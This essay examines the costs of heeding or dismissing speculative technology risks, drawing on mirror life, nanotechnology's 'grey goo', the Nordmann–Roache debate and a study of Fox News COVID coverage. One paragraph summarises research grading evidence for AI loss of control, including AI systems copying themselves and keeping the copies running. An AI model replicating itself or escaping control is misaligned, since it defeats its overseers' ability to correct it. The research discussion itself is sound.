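# The costs of neglecting speculative technology risks: complacency and attention

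## What is a speculative technology risk, and what can it cost to ignore one or to attend to one?

A speculative technology risk is a possible harm from a new technology that people infer from theory, analogy or extrapolation before anyone has observed it. Scholars have argued over how to handle such risks since the 1970s, when nuclear power was the leading case. Artificial intelligence is the most disputed case today. Some writers hold that attending to harms nobody has seen is wasteful, or that it diverts attention from people whom technology already hurts. Others reply that telling people to ignore such harms makes developers and the public careless. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher of science Huw Price (2022) explains that speculation is hard to avoid with the largest risks because they are novel and rare, which leaves little data to go on.

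Investors and insurers use the phrase "speculative risk" differently. TechTarget's *speculative risk* defines it as a risk that someone takes on voluntarily and that may end in profit or loss, such as a bet or an investment. In the technology sense, "speculative" describes the state of the evidence. It does not imply a chance of gain, and the people exposed to the harm may never have agreed to it.

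### Degrees of speculation

Technology risks can be more or less speculative. With asbestos, doctors could already see lung disease in patients, and regulators lacked only proof that the fibre caused it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that this proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

Assessing the risk of a new kind of engine takes more inference because nobody has yet breathed its exhaust. But a chemist who knows the fuel can predict the pollutants, and medical researchers know what those pollutants do to lungs. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, makes the same point: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Established science can still link a new machine to the harm it might cause.

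Mirror life is a more distant risk. The molecules of all known organisms have a characteristic handedness, and a mirror organism would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that mirror bacteria could escape immune detection, cause fatal infections and spread through ecosystems unchecked by natural predators. No such organism exists. Scientists who had warned about mirror life in *Science* estimated in Think Global Health that someone could build one within 10 to 30 years, but said the threat was not imminent. The harm depends on a laboratory succeeding, the organism getting out, and immune systems failing as theory predicts.

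Weak evidence for a risk does not mean the risk is improbable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the strength of evidence and does not estimate likelihood. It grades 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to developers losing the ability to predict or steer a system. Raters judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its result would carry over to real use. The paper labels a property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" if the evidence is good, "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible" if it is weaker, and "speculative" if it is among the poorest or most contradictory. Most properties were rated "weakly plausible". Autonomous replication,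 the ability of a system to copy itself and keep the copies running, was rated "speculative" because the only two studies of it had opposing results. The labels also apply only to the contributing properties. A permanent loss of human control would remain speculative in the broader sense even if every property were rated "highly plausible", because nobody has observed one.

The risks of a single technology can therefore range from well documented to speculative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, while the case for some future risks rests on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

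### Four outcomes

When someone warns of a speculative risk, the risk is either real or not, and others either heed the warning or ignore it. The four combinations have different costs.

| | The risk is real | The risk is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **People heed the warning** | They avert or reduce the harm. They pay for study and precautions, and give up whatever benefits the precautions block. | False alarm. They pay the same costs and prevent nothing, though they may learn something. |
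| **People do not heed it** | Missed warning. They suffer the harm, and then pay for late and often more expensive controls. | They pay nothing and lose nothing. |

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies, calls a missed warning a "false negative". It uses "false positive" only for cases in which a government regulated as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary. This excludes false alarms that led only to a few research papers, which cost much less than unnecessary regulation.

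Some of these costs are easier to see than others. The victims of a missed warning are visible, but when people heed a warning in time, there is nothing to see, and the warning may later pass for a false alarm. The benefits that a needless ban prevents are just as hard to see. People overlook them partly because, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, they feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain of the same size. The bottom right cell also covers two cases with the same outcome. People may have ignored the unreal risk because they examined it and found the case for it poor, or because they never looked. Only the people who looked have reason to expect as good a result next time.

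No one can eliminate both false positives and false negatives. Virus-scanning software that flags every suspicious program will flag some harmless ones, and a more permissive setting will let some viruses through. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists would ordinarily rather miss a real effect for a while than accept a false one. A regulator deciding whether a substance is safe may have good reason to prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. Price argues that when the possible harm is a catastrophe, a false negative is by definition very harmful. He also concedes that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing than have been vindicated by later evidence, so a society that listens to more warnings will hear more false ones.

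### Attention and restriction

The word "attention" covers at least four things in this debate: public worry, expert thought, research money, and political or regulatory time. Each has an attention cost, which is what people give up by directing it to one risk instead of another use, and the four are scarce in different ways.

Political time is the clearest case of scarcity. A legislature has only so many sitting days, so an hour spent on mirror bacteria is unavailable for other business. Research projects compete in the same way within a fixed budget, but a new donor can enlarge the budget. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, for example, funded a project on extreme technological risk at the Cambridge centre that Price co-founded, and the grant alone does not show whether the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. Expert thought is specialised, so a physicist who stops calculating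 the hazards of a particle collider cannot simply take up epidemiology instead. Public worry depends more on how vivid a risk is than on the numbers, and Sunstein contrasts the great concern over air travel with the little attention people pay to heat waves.

Some work helps with both speculative and familiar risks. Uuk and colleagues point out that testing an AI system's powers of persuasion helps researchers study deliberate misuse by people as well as loss of control. Part of the attention given to loss of control, the more speculative risk, therefore doesn't take attention away from misuse.

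Attending to a risk is different from restricting the technology. Studying a risk costs a society salaries, equipment and the time of the people involved. Banning a useful technology costs far more, because the society gives up everything the technology would have delivered. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only further research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls. Reasons to oppose a ban are therefore not reasons to oppose a study, although people who fear a ban may oppose a study that could lead to one.

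Restrictions also vary in breadth. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror life, and some people worried that too broad a restriction would stop valuable research. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) distinguishes mirror molecules from self-sufficient mirror cells that can replicate. A rule against building the cells could allow most work on the molecules to continue, so it would block less research than a rule against both.

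### Complacency and reasoned low priority

Complacency is unjustified confidence in safety that leads people to watch, check or prepare less. A small-scale example is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a tendency to trust the output of AI systems without enough scrutiny. On a larger scale, *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the essayist Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the assumption that the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen.

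A person who gives a risk a reasoned low priority may behave much like a complacent person from day to day, and may spend nothing on the risk. But the first person has considered how likely and how large the harm is, has judged that other things come first, and can name a finding that would change the ranking. Such judgements are unavoidable. Uuk and colleagues reject weak evidence as a reason to dismiss a risk, but they also accept that a society would exhaust its resources if it tried to mitigate every imaginable risk.

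Dismissing a risk goes further than giving it low priority, because it means telling others that the risk doesn't deserve consideration at all. Price describes how dismissal can reinforce itself through what he calls a reputation trap, in which a subject's reputation is so bad that any scientist who examines it with an open mind risks sharing the disgrace. The people best placed to check the dismissal then stay away. As a result, the risk may be neglected, meaning that it gets less study or preparation than its probability and size warrant. This isn't always the result, because some subjects deserve their bad reputation.

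An argument strong enough to justify giving the risk of a laboratory fire low priority may be too weak when the risk is to all life on Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers the hypothesis that a physics experiment might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would destroy the Earth. Physicists can reasonably answer such a hypothesis by showing that it contradicts well-established principles or implies effects that somebody would almost certainly have noticed already. But the paper argues that the resulting limits on the probability were not low enough for a harm of that scale.

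### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known argument against waiting for the evidence comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes a 1980 passage in which he observed that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow".

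A new technology's effects are hard to predict because the technology is still changing, and many effects appear only once large numbers of people use it and arrange their lives around it. By then the technology is hard to change, because firms, workers and customers have an interest in keeping things as they are. For example, *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how car manufacturers put millions of polluting vehicles on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

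The same article argues that the dilemma is real but less crippling than its strongest version implies. When a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as a new engine does through its exhaust, regulators can know a good deal early. Civil aviation and nuclear power can fail in rare, complicated ways that are hard to predict, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Control is harder when the mechanism of harm is new, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a broad, loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI fits that last description, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a very similar "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules and delaying may leave society exposed.

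Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless, and Genus and Stirling stress his interest in keeping technology correctable. For instance, a society can keep several technical options open, or prefer many small installations to a few very large ones, so that mistakes are easier to undo. The dilemma makes early study of speculative risks especially valuable, because it can supply some of the missing knowledge while the technology is still easy to change. This works only if study can answer the question before the technology spreads.

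### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the usual name for the idea that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong form is commonly associated with the Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and activists issued in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even without an established causal link, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Defenders add that the proponent need only show safety to some threshold short of absolute certainty.

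Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle as a truism, useful against people who demand proof before acting. He rejects the strong form, which he takes to require regulation whenever a harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that it gives no direction, because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk. For example, a country that refuses nuclear reactors as a precaution may burn more coal, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010.

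Even a formal rule does not settle what caution requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake appears to be dying and nobody fully understands why. The authorities can add iron acetate, which will harm animals that drink the water (a loss of 5), or do nothing. If the lake dies, the loss is 12. Some scientists think the chemical will save the lake, others that the lake will recover anyway, and others that it will die regardless. In these three cases, adding the chemical yields −5, −5 and −17 respectively, and doing nothing yields −12, 0 and −12.

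The maximin rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad. It favours doing nothing, since −12 is better than −17. The minimax regret rule picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available choice. Adding the chemical could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so this rule favours adding the chemical. Hansson defends maximin as the truly precautionary rule, while other writers defend minimax regret.

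### Two empirical claims

Much of the dispute over speculative risks concerns two claims about how people behave. The first is that dismissal causes complacency, meaning that when a respected person says a risk deserves no consideration, listeners become more confident than the evidence allows, and they check and prepare less. To test this claim, a researcher would have to compare people who heard a dismissal with people who heard nothing, and ideally also with people who heard a reasoned case for giving the risk low priority. A change in what people do would be stronger evidence than a change in the opinions they state.

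The other claim is the distraction hypothesis, that attention to speculative risks reduces attention to present harms. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) reports the worry that efforts to mitigate speculative risks might divert attention from more pressing issues. It also reports the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's broader charge that speculation wastes ethical concern. Confirming the hypothesis requires showing that present harms receive less worry, expert work, funding or political time than they otherwise would have. Any one of these four can fall without the others falling. Evidence that people talk more about distant dangers is not enough.

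Both claims can be true. Dismissing a speculative risk would then make people less careful about it and also free some attention for harms already under way. Whether to speak up about the risk would depend on how large each effect is.

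## Is it a waste of ethical concern to debate harms that may never arise?

Nordmann's charge that speculation wastes ethical concern came out of a dispute over nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms. Eric Drexler popularised the word in 1986 with his book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined molecular machines that could manufacture goods and copy themselves. If the copying got out of control, the machines might turn the whole world into "grey goo".

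Laboratories learned to make much simpler products, including carbon nanotubes and other tiny particles for use in electrical circuits, textiles and cosmetics. Matter at that scale can have unusual electrical, optical and magnetic properties, and scientists began to ask whether the particles might also be toxic. King, Whitaker and Jones write in *Speculative Ethics* that the grey goo scenario nevertheless dominated the public's picture of the field.

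### The "if and then" argument

Nordmann's own examples came mostly from human enhancement, but he meant his criticism to cover speculation about nanotechnology in general. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to a particular kind of statement. It opens by suggesting that some technology might become possible and closes with a consequence that demands attention now. By the end of the sentence, the writer is treating a bare possibility as if it were inevitable. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". His argument can be set out in five steps:

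1. A writer says "if this technology becomes possible", although it would take scientific breakthroughs that nobody has made.
2. The writer continues "then we must deal with its consequences", as though the technology were on its way.
3. Other people debate the consequences, and their debate makes the technology look more credible than the evidence warrants.
4. Ethical concern is scarce, so the debate uses up thought that could have gone elsewhere.
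5. Technologies that are already changing people's lives therefore receive less scrutiny than they should.

Life extension is one of Nordmann's examples. He accepts as legitimate the statement that if people could conquer ageing and become immortal, they would have to ask whether withholding immortality was tantamount to murder. This commits nobody to anything until people can conquer ageing. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder, and everyone has a duty to support the research, however remote its success. Nordmann does not quote anyone who goes this far. The closest is Aubrey de Grey, an advocate of anti-ageing research, who said only that he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

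His example of mind-reading machines is better supported. In November 2006, legal and data protection experts met in Germany to discuss whether brain images would need privacy protection if they captured a person's thoughts. Other enthusiasts pointed to devices that let completely immobilised patients spell out words on a screen by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. The draft minutes of one workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, the devices might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020.

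Two measurements are too few to support such a forecast. If the speed rose by the same amount every year, it would reach about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or some 21 letters, but if it multiplied by twenty every four years, it would pass a million bits. Nordmann also objects, more basically, that spelling faster is not a step towards having one's thoughts read. A thought has meaning, and he doubts that science has made any progress in finding meanings as physical objects in the brain. So a steep rise in spelling speed would not be evidence that mind-reading was near.

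Nordmann accepts some kinds of concern about the future. He contrasts these cases with global warming, where the public and politicians satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, before looking for ways to slow it. Their response did not depend on assuming a scientific breakthrough, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. He also accepts far-fetched thought experiments, because philosophers can learn from an imaginary case without believing in it.

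In the same article, Nordmann also argues that people cannot intelligibly imagine themselves as something other than they are, so they have no standpoint from which to judge a radically improved humanity. Even if this is true, the argument applies only to enhancement and not to physical dangers, because anyone can understand what it would mean for grey goo to cover the Earth.

### The plea for less speculation

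Two years later, in *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) applied the argument to nanotechnology ethics as a whole. In 2003, three researchers at the University of Toronto had warned that ethics lagged behind the science. By 2009 the field had its own journal, at least ten monographs and edited volumes, and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought that most of this work had gone too far ahead of the science, discussing devices that could read thoughts while more significant developments went largely unexamined.

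Nordmann and Rip give two examples of neglected developments. They say that nanotechnology ethicists mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes act directly on the brain, and paid relatively little attention to remote monitoring of patients. Deep-brain stimulation was already helping patients with Parkinson's disease, and doctors could also use it to alter moods and even personalities. Remote monitoring was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals.

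The editors of a book on nanoethics defended speculation as a kind of insurance, arguing that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this comparison leaves out the attention speculation takes from other ethical questions, which may matter more.

Critics of speculative ethics also argue that it can serve as publicity. When philosophers debate the ethics of a predicted device, they make the prediction more credible. The most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for such debates. Frightening visions can also damage the reputation of ordinary, unrelated research.

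Nordmann and Rip want more "reality checks" on claims about the future. Nordmann had already made specific proposals, which the blog post *Against nanoethics* lists. He wanted a scientific academy to report on whether Drexler's molecular manufacturing was a real possibility, and a committee of historians and statisticians to assess the thesis that technology grows exponentially. A society that followed this advice would not be neglecting the risk, because experts would examine the "if" before everyone else debated the "then".

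### Does Nordmann show that concern is misallocated?

Nordmann is right that dropping an "if" is a mistake, but a writer can correct it by putting the "if" back. For example, the writer could say that self-replicating machines would be catastrophic if anyone could build them, and that nobody yet knows whether anyone can. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* similarly recommends that researchers acknowledge when their work is speculative and ground it in solid scientific knowledge. A properly stated conditional may still justify some work now. The fallacy shows that some people argue badly for attending to a risk, but it doesn't settle how much attention the risk should get.

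The claim that concern is misallocated rests on the distraction hypothesis, for which Nordmann and Rip offer little evidence. They count the publications in their field but do not sort them by subject. The two developments they consider neglected may have been overlooked for reasons unrelated to thought-reading devices.

Other accounts of nanotechnology ethics make it look less futuristic. Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, notes that many authors frame the issues in terms of risks and benefits. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, write that such frameworks emphasised the risks of nanoparticles and people's willingness to accept them. They share Nordmann's worry about speculation and warn quantum technology researchers against repeating the experience. But if nanoparticles were a prominent topic in the field, "too futuristic" describes at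 most part of it.

The evidence on robot rights has a similar gap. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) argues that institutions should prioritize documented harms from biased algorithms, but concedes that its data do not show speculative ethics displacing research on those harms.

King and colleagues give an example that does suggest crowding out, but speculation is not the cause. They say that ethical debate about stem cells has been so preoccupied with the moral status of embryos that other important issues, including informed consent and the exploitation of women, have been neglected. They take this as proof that moral consideration is scarce. But researchers already destroy embryos to obtain the cells, so the example shows that ethicists can misallocate their concern even when the issue is a present one.

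Nordmann's approach also depends on people being able to tell which futures are credible, and his own judgements have held up unevenly. His examples of "if and then" thinking include proposals to change criminal law so that intelligent machines could be held responsible for their actions. He also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that people should consider the possibility of human-level artificial intelligence within 50 years because nobody could safely assume it would not happen. Nordmann was right that failing to rule something out does not make it likely, but this flaw in Bostrom's argument was not evidence that human-level AI was remote. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible", and less than 20 years later the risks of general-purpose AI are the subject of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

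### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. According to King and colleagues, who go on to criticise her reply, she argues that some possible futures contain great harms or great benefits, and that people need to work out which are which so that they can avoid the harms and pursue the benefits. This requires ethical judgement, so ethicists should consider future possibilities. If they dealt only with current problems, science would develop without moral guidance, and ethicists could help only once a problem had arisen or was about to. In this account, Roache defends speculation for the guidance it gives, and does not claim that people become complacent when told to stop speculating.

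Her examples vary in strength. Two of them are embryo selection, developed in response to genetic disorders, and carbon capture, developed in response to global warming. Somebody had to imagine each technique before it existed and decide whether it was worth having. King and colleagues object that these disorders and global warming were current problems, so a critic of speculation could approve of working on them. But they accept that solving a current problem may require speculation about possible solutions. A rule that confined ethicists to existing technologies would therefore hinder them even on the problems that Nordmann wants them to address.

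Another example is antibiotic resistance. Roache says total resistance, where no drug works, has not happened yet but is still worth preparing for. King and colleagues reply that partial resistance already kills people. They cite a report that methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common hospital infection, increased mortality by 33 per cent during two influenza seasons in the 2000s. New treatments would help with both partial and total resistance. King and colleagues also concede that preparing for total resistance would be right even if it brought no benefit today.

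This concession is significant, but the example does not refute Nordmann. Doctors can already observe resistance spreading, so total resistance would continue a known trend, as further global warming would. Nordmann objects to concern about harms that depend on a breakthrough.

Roache also asks what we would do about a child trapped in a cave who is very unlikely to be found alive. Most people would be horrified if the rescue team stayed at home because the odds were poor, and she concludes that a sufficiently valuable outcome can justify effort even when success is improbable. King and colleagues change the example so that several children are trapped in different caves and there are too few rescuers to search them all at once. The rescuers should then start where the chance of success is greatest. This is a fair correction, since ethicists also have more problems than they have time for.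 They may have good reason to consider an unlikely outcome if enough is at stake, but they should still take probability into account when deciding what to work on first.

Roache grants that some projects are too speculative to pursue when resources are limited. But she argues that judgements about what will benefit society are fallible and vulnerable to fads and prejudice. She thinks people should start by reflecting on "where our most important values lie" and how to promote them.

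### The particle collider

Roache's most extreme example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and went to court to stop the collider. Roache cites the lawsuit as evidence that people take even very unlikely harms seriously when the stakes are high enough.

King and colleagues answer that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously, not that they were right to. They add that if any chance of catastrophe above zero were enough to justify a ban, chemists would have to stop making new substances, because a newly synthesised chemical might conceivably start a reaction that destroys the ozone layer and all life with it.

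The collider's safety reviewers also considered the danger. According to Physics World, their reviews rested on the observation that cosmic rays strike objects throughout the universe billions of times a second, with higher energies than the machine can produce, and leave them intact. The reviewers could use existing knowledge without halting the project. As the discussion of "killer strangelets" showed, critics can still ask whether such arguments establish a low enough probability when the whole planet is at stake. The case supports Roache's view that a remote catastrophe can merit examination, but it does not support a ban.

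### When nobody can estimate the probability

The rescuers in the modified cave example can compare their chances from one cave to the next, but people who worried about grey goo had no such figures. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* notes that the usual definition of risk, probability multiplied by impact, is hard to apply when the probability is unknown. It also argues that a very large impact can make even a low-probability scenario worth serious thought, but calling a probability "low" requires some estimate of it.

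Roache's emphasis on value helps less here than it does with antibiotic resistance. We can use values to judge that the end of life on Earth would be worse than an outbreak of skin rashes, but not to decide whether to worry more about self-replicating machines or a chemical that destroys the ozone layer, because the loss would be the same in both cases. Values can also support opposite conclusions. Someone might argue that molecular machines would cure most diseases, and that refusing to develop them would be the greater disaster.

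King and colleagues raise a related objection, that ethicists would have to imagine and evaluate every possibility, however unlikely, to find out which ones matter. Roache's position does not require this. A doctor can rule out many illnesses without ordering a test for each, and ethicists could likewise consider most possibilities briefly and study only a few at length. But they would need some way to choose those few, and value alone does not provide one.

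When no probability is available, it also helps to ask whether experts could find out more at a reasonable cost. The collider reviewers could, and Nordmann thought a scientific academy could do the same for molecular manufacturing. His proposal fits well with Roache's position, because the severity of the harm is a reason to commission the study, and the study might provide the rough probability needed to estimate the expected loss.

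Early debate is also more useful when a problem would be hard to fix later. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* gives the example of large quantum computers, whose core capabilities could undermine current security protocols. Engineers could not fully remove that danger by adapting the computers later. Early debate is less useful when users can report a fault and the manufacturer can correct it.

King and colleagues take what they call a middle ground. They would give current and imminent problems an initial advantage, then weigh speculative ones against them by how much harm or benefit is at stake and how likely it is. This is close to the reasoned low priority described earlier, and it works only as well as the estimates it relies on.

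### What speculation can support

Some philosophers accept speculative work but limit what people may conclude from it. Armin Grunwald argues that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies if its authors make clear what is known about the future they describe. He calls such work "explorative philosophy" rather than applied ethics. It may examine what a vision of the future means, how it depicts human beings and what knowledge supports it.

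The new name makes the status of the work clearer, which should help prevent foreshortening, but it does not reduce the attention the work takes. A philosopher exploring the meaning of immortality has no more time for deep-brain stimulation than one who claims to be doing applied ethics on the same subject. Exploratory work therefore still has to justify the time it takes. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011), a reply to Nordmann and Rip, suggests how it might do so, arguing that speculation can bring out values people would otherwise overlook and raise questions nobody would otherwise ask.

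Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, concludes that examples of idealised technologies can yield theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations. She imagines "Cognitive Enhancer X", a completely safe pill that relieves fatigue, and asks whether a surgeon should have to take it. We can learn something about the duties of professionals from this example, but the Royal College of Surgeons could not use it to decide what to say about modafinil, a real drug that promotes wakefulness, because modafinil has side effects, works differently in different people and affects how much sleep they need later.

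Her conclusion is sound for detailed rules about using a product, but too strict for some earlier decisions. People can recommend that experts find out whether a molecular machine is feasible without knowing how it would work. A rule against building a dangerous type of machine also doesn't always require a detailed design, if people can get what they want by safer means.

*Ethics Readiness of Technology* applies the distinction to the stages of a technology's development. Engineers often grade a technology by its "readiness level", from basic research to working product, and the paper proposes a matching scale for ethics. At the early levels, ethicists should study the promises people make about a technology, who makes them and who would bear the effects. They should turn to the technology's likely consequences as these become clearer. This approach would have suited much of the debate about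 thought-reading devices, but it suits sudden and irreversible harms less well because of the Collingridge dilemma. The paper partly allows for this by accepting that some low-probability scenarios deserve serious consideration early.

### What became of the two worries

Grey goo dropped out of expert debate, although no one had proved it impossible. By 2004, Drexler had acknowledged that nanoscale manufacturing does not require machines that copy themselves, so banning such machines could remove the danger. According to King and colleagues, he also complained that the old fears were interfering with current research. The scenario had somewhat damaged the field's reputation, and some environmental groups had apparently used it to win support for other campaigns.

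The concern about self-replicating machines is therefore not a clear case of a false alarm. It became clear that nobody needed such machines, but later evidence did not show that they would be harmless or could never exist. The speculation also led to a practical recommendation, since someone who wanted the benefits of nanoscale manufacturing could support a ban on self-replicating machines and give up little.

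Nordmann observed in 2007 that scientific questions about the toxicity of nanoparticles had "finally" led to a new discussion of how to govern risk. King and colleagues later found that informed debate had come to focus on toxicity, effects on living organisms and the economic consequences of the technology. They think grey goo had probably taken up attention that ethicists could have given to these issues sooner. They do not measure this effect, and the order of events does not establish it. Concern about grey goo may have delayed the work on toxicity, or it may have drawn people into the field who then moved on to toxicity.

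The toxicity of nanoparticles was also partly speculative, and King and colleagues still wrote of "possible toxicity". It differed from the threat of self-replicating machines mainly in being easier to investigate. A toxicologist could expose cells or algae to a particle and measure the result, but nobody had a self-replicating machine to test.

Nordmann describes the toxicity debate as a product of ethicists' patience in waiting for a genuine problem to arise. By waiting, they avoided the mistake of treating a possibility as a fact. But it also meant that the particles came before the debate about how to govern their risks, the order of events that worried Collingridge.

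## Does dismissing a risk make the public complacent?

Nordmann and his critics argued mostly about how ethicists should spend their time. The claim that dismissing a risk causes complacency is about a much larger group, the people who hear an expert, a minister or a television host say that a danger isn't worth worrying about.

Comparing people who heard a risk dismissed with people who heard nothing is most reliable when people are assigned to the two groups at random, because people usually choose whom to listen to. Someone who already doubts a danger may seek out a commentator who doubts it too. The commentator's audience would then contain many careless people even if the broadcasts had no effect on them.

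The answer may also depend on what the researcher measures. A message can change what people believe about a risk, which policies they support, or what they do. A person may conclude that a danger is smaller than it seemed and still favour a law against it. Members of the public can take few precautions of their own against many speculative technology risks, such as mirror bacteria, so complacency would mostly show in how they vote, what they buy and what they ask of governments.

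People who become less concerned about a risk are not always complacent, because they may have heard a good argument for worrying less. People may also relax because earlier warnings did not come true, even if nobody has dismissed the latest one.

### Two programmes on one network

Something close to such a test took place on American television in early 2020. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022; final version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, 2023) compared the audiences of *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, two opinion programmes that Fox News broadcast back to back. Each had about four million viewers a day and took a conservative line. A computer analysis of their 2019 transcripts found that they covered similar topics in similar ways.

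Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity covered COVID-19 differently at first. From late January, Carlson repeatedly told his viewers that the virus was a serious threat to the United States. Hannity mentioned it when the first American case appeared, then hardly at all until the end of February, when he played down the danger and accused Democrats of using it against the government. By the middle of March, he too was describing the situation as serious.

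On 3 April, the researchers surveyed Republicans aged 55 or older, of whom 1,045 watched Fox News at least once a week. They asked when each person had first significantly changed any behaviour because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more or avoiding large events. After adjusting for demographic differences and for the other programmes people watched, they found that Hannity's viewers had changed about four and a half days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three and a half days earlier. In the whole sample, 16 per cent had changed any behaviour before 1 March. Watching *Hannity* lowered the chance of changing by that date by about 11 percentage points, and watching Carlson raised it by about 12.

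The survey relied on people recalling dates from weeks before, and less cautious people may have preferred Hannity in the first place, so the researchers turned to records of cases and deaths in 3,100 counties. Simply comparing counties could also mislead, since places that prefer Hannity might differ in other ways that help a virus spread. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how many people watch a programme but should have no other connection to the disease.

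Their instrument relies on some people turning on the television at a certain hour and watching whatever is on. In areas where many households have a set on during Hannity's slot and Fox News is popular, more of them will end up watching Hannity. The researchers multiplied the share of households watching other channels in that slot by the share of viewers that Fox News attracted at other times of the evening. They controlled separately for local viewing hours and for the popularity of Fox News, so their estimate depends on the combination of the two. The instrument was not significantly correlated with a county's Republican vote or with residents' belief in human-caused climate change.

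The table gives the estimated effect on cumulative cases and deaths of a one-standard-deviation difference between counties in how much people watched *Hannity* relative to Carlson. Standard deviation is a common measure of spread.

| Date in 2020 | Cases, with the instrument | Deaths, with the instrument | Deaths, simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 36% more | No clear effect | No clear effect |
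| 28 March | No clear effect | 26% more | 4% more |
| 4 April | No clear effect | 38% more | 6% more |
| 11 April | No clear effect | 33% more | 9% more |

The direction of the effect on deaths is better established than its size. The margin of error around the 38 per cent estimate runs from roughly 8 to 67 per cent, and the estimate for 11 April is not statistically significant at the usual level. Bursztyn and colleagues regard the simple comparison as a plausible lower bound.

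The order of events is evidence that the coverage affected behaviour, cases and deaths. The gap between the two programmes' coverage was widest in mid-February. The gap in their viewers' behaviour peaked about two weeks later, the effect on cases about two weeks after that, and the effect on deaths later still. A permanent difference between the two audiences would not explain why the effects appeared in this order and then faded.

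The researchers also had one direct record of behaviour, location data from mobile phones. In the first half of March, fewer people stayed at home all day in counties where people watched relatively more *Hannity*, but the difference was never more than about 0.8 percentage points. A second set of phone data gave a similar estimate, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The researchers think that keeping a distance and avoiding crowds mattered more than staying at home at that stage, and their evidence on those habits comes from the survey.

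In a separate experiment, the researchers asked about 1,000 regular viewers of Fox News and MSNBC to guess a statistic, such as the unemployment rate on a past date. Each viewer could first choose a clip from a straight news programme or an opinion programme. About 75 per cent of the Fox viewers and 60 per cent of the MSNBC viewers picked an opinion programme, and raising the prize for a correct guess from $10 to $100 made no clear difference. Many viewers apparently rely on opinion hosts for facts, which helps explain why they would act on what a host says about a virus.

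It is less clear that dismissal caused the harm. When the two hosts' coverage differed most, Hannity was not discussing the virus at all, so his viewers were missing a warning that Carlson's viewers heard. The county estimates compare Hannity with Carlson, so part of the difference may be lives that Carlson's warnings saved. The survey separates the effects of dismissal and warning better because it compares each audience with other Fox viewers, but the other programmes were covering the virus too. The study is good evidence that people act on what a trusted host tells them about a danger, but it can't show how much worse it is to tell them not to worry than to tell them nothing.

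### From a virus to a technology

In February 2020, a large COVID-19 epidemic in the United States was still a forecast, and Anthony Fauci, a leading government expert on infectious disease, was among those suggesting that the virus would probably be contained. COVID-19 was not a technology, however, and it was less speculative than mirror life because people in China were already dying of it.

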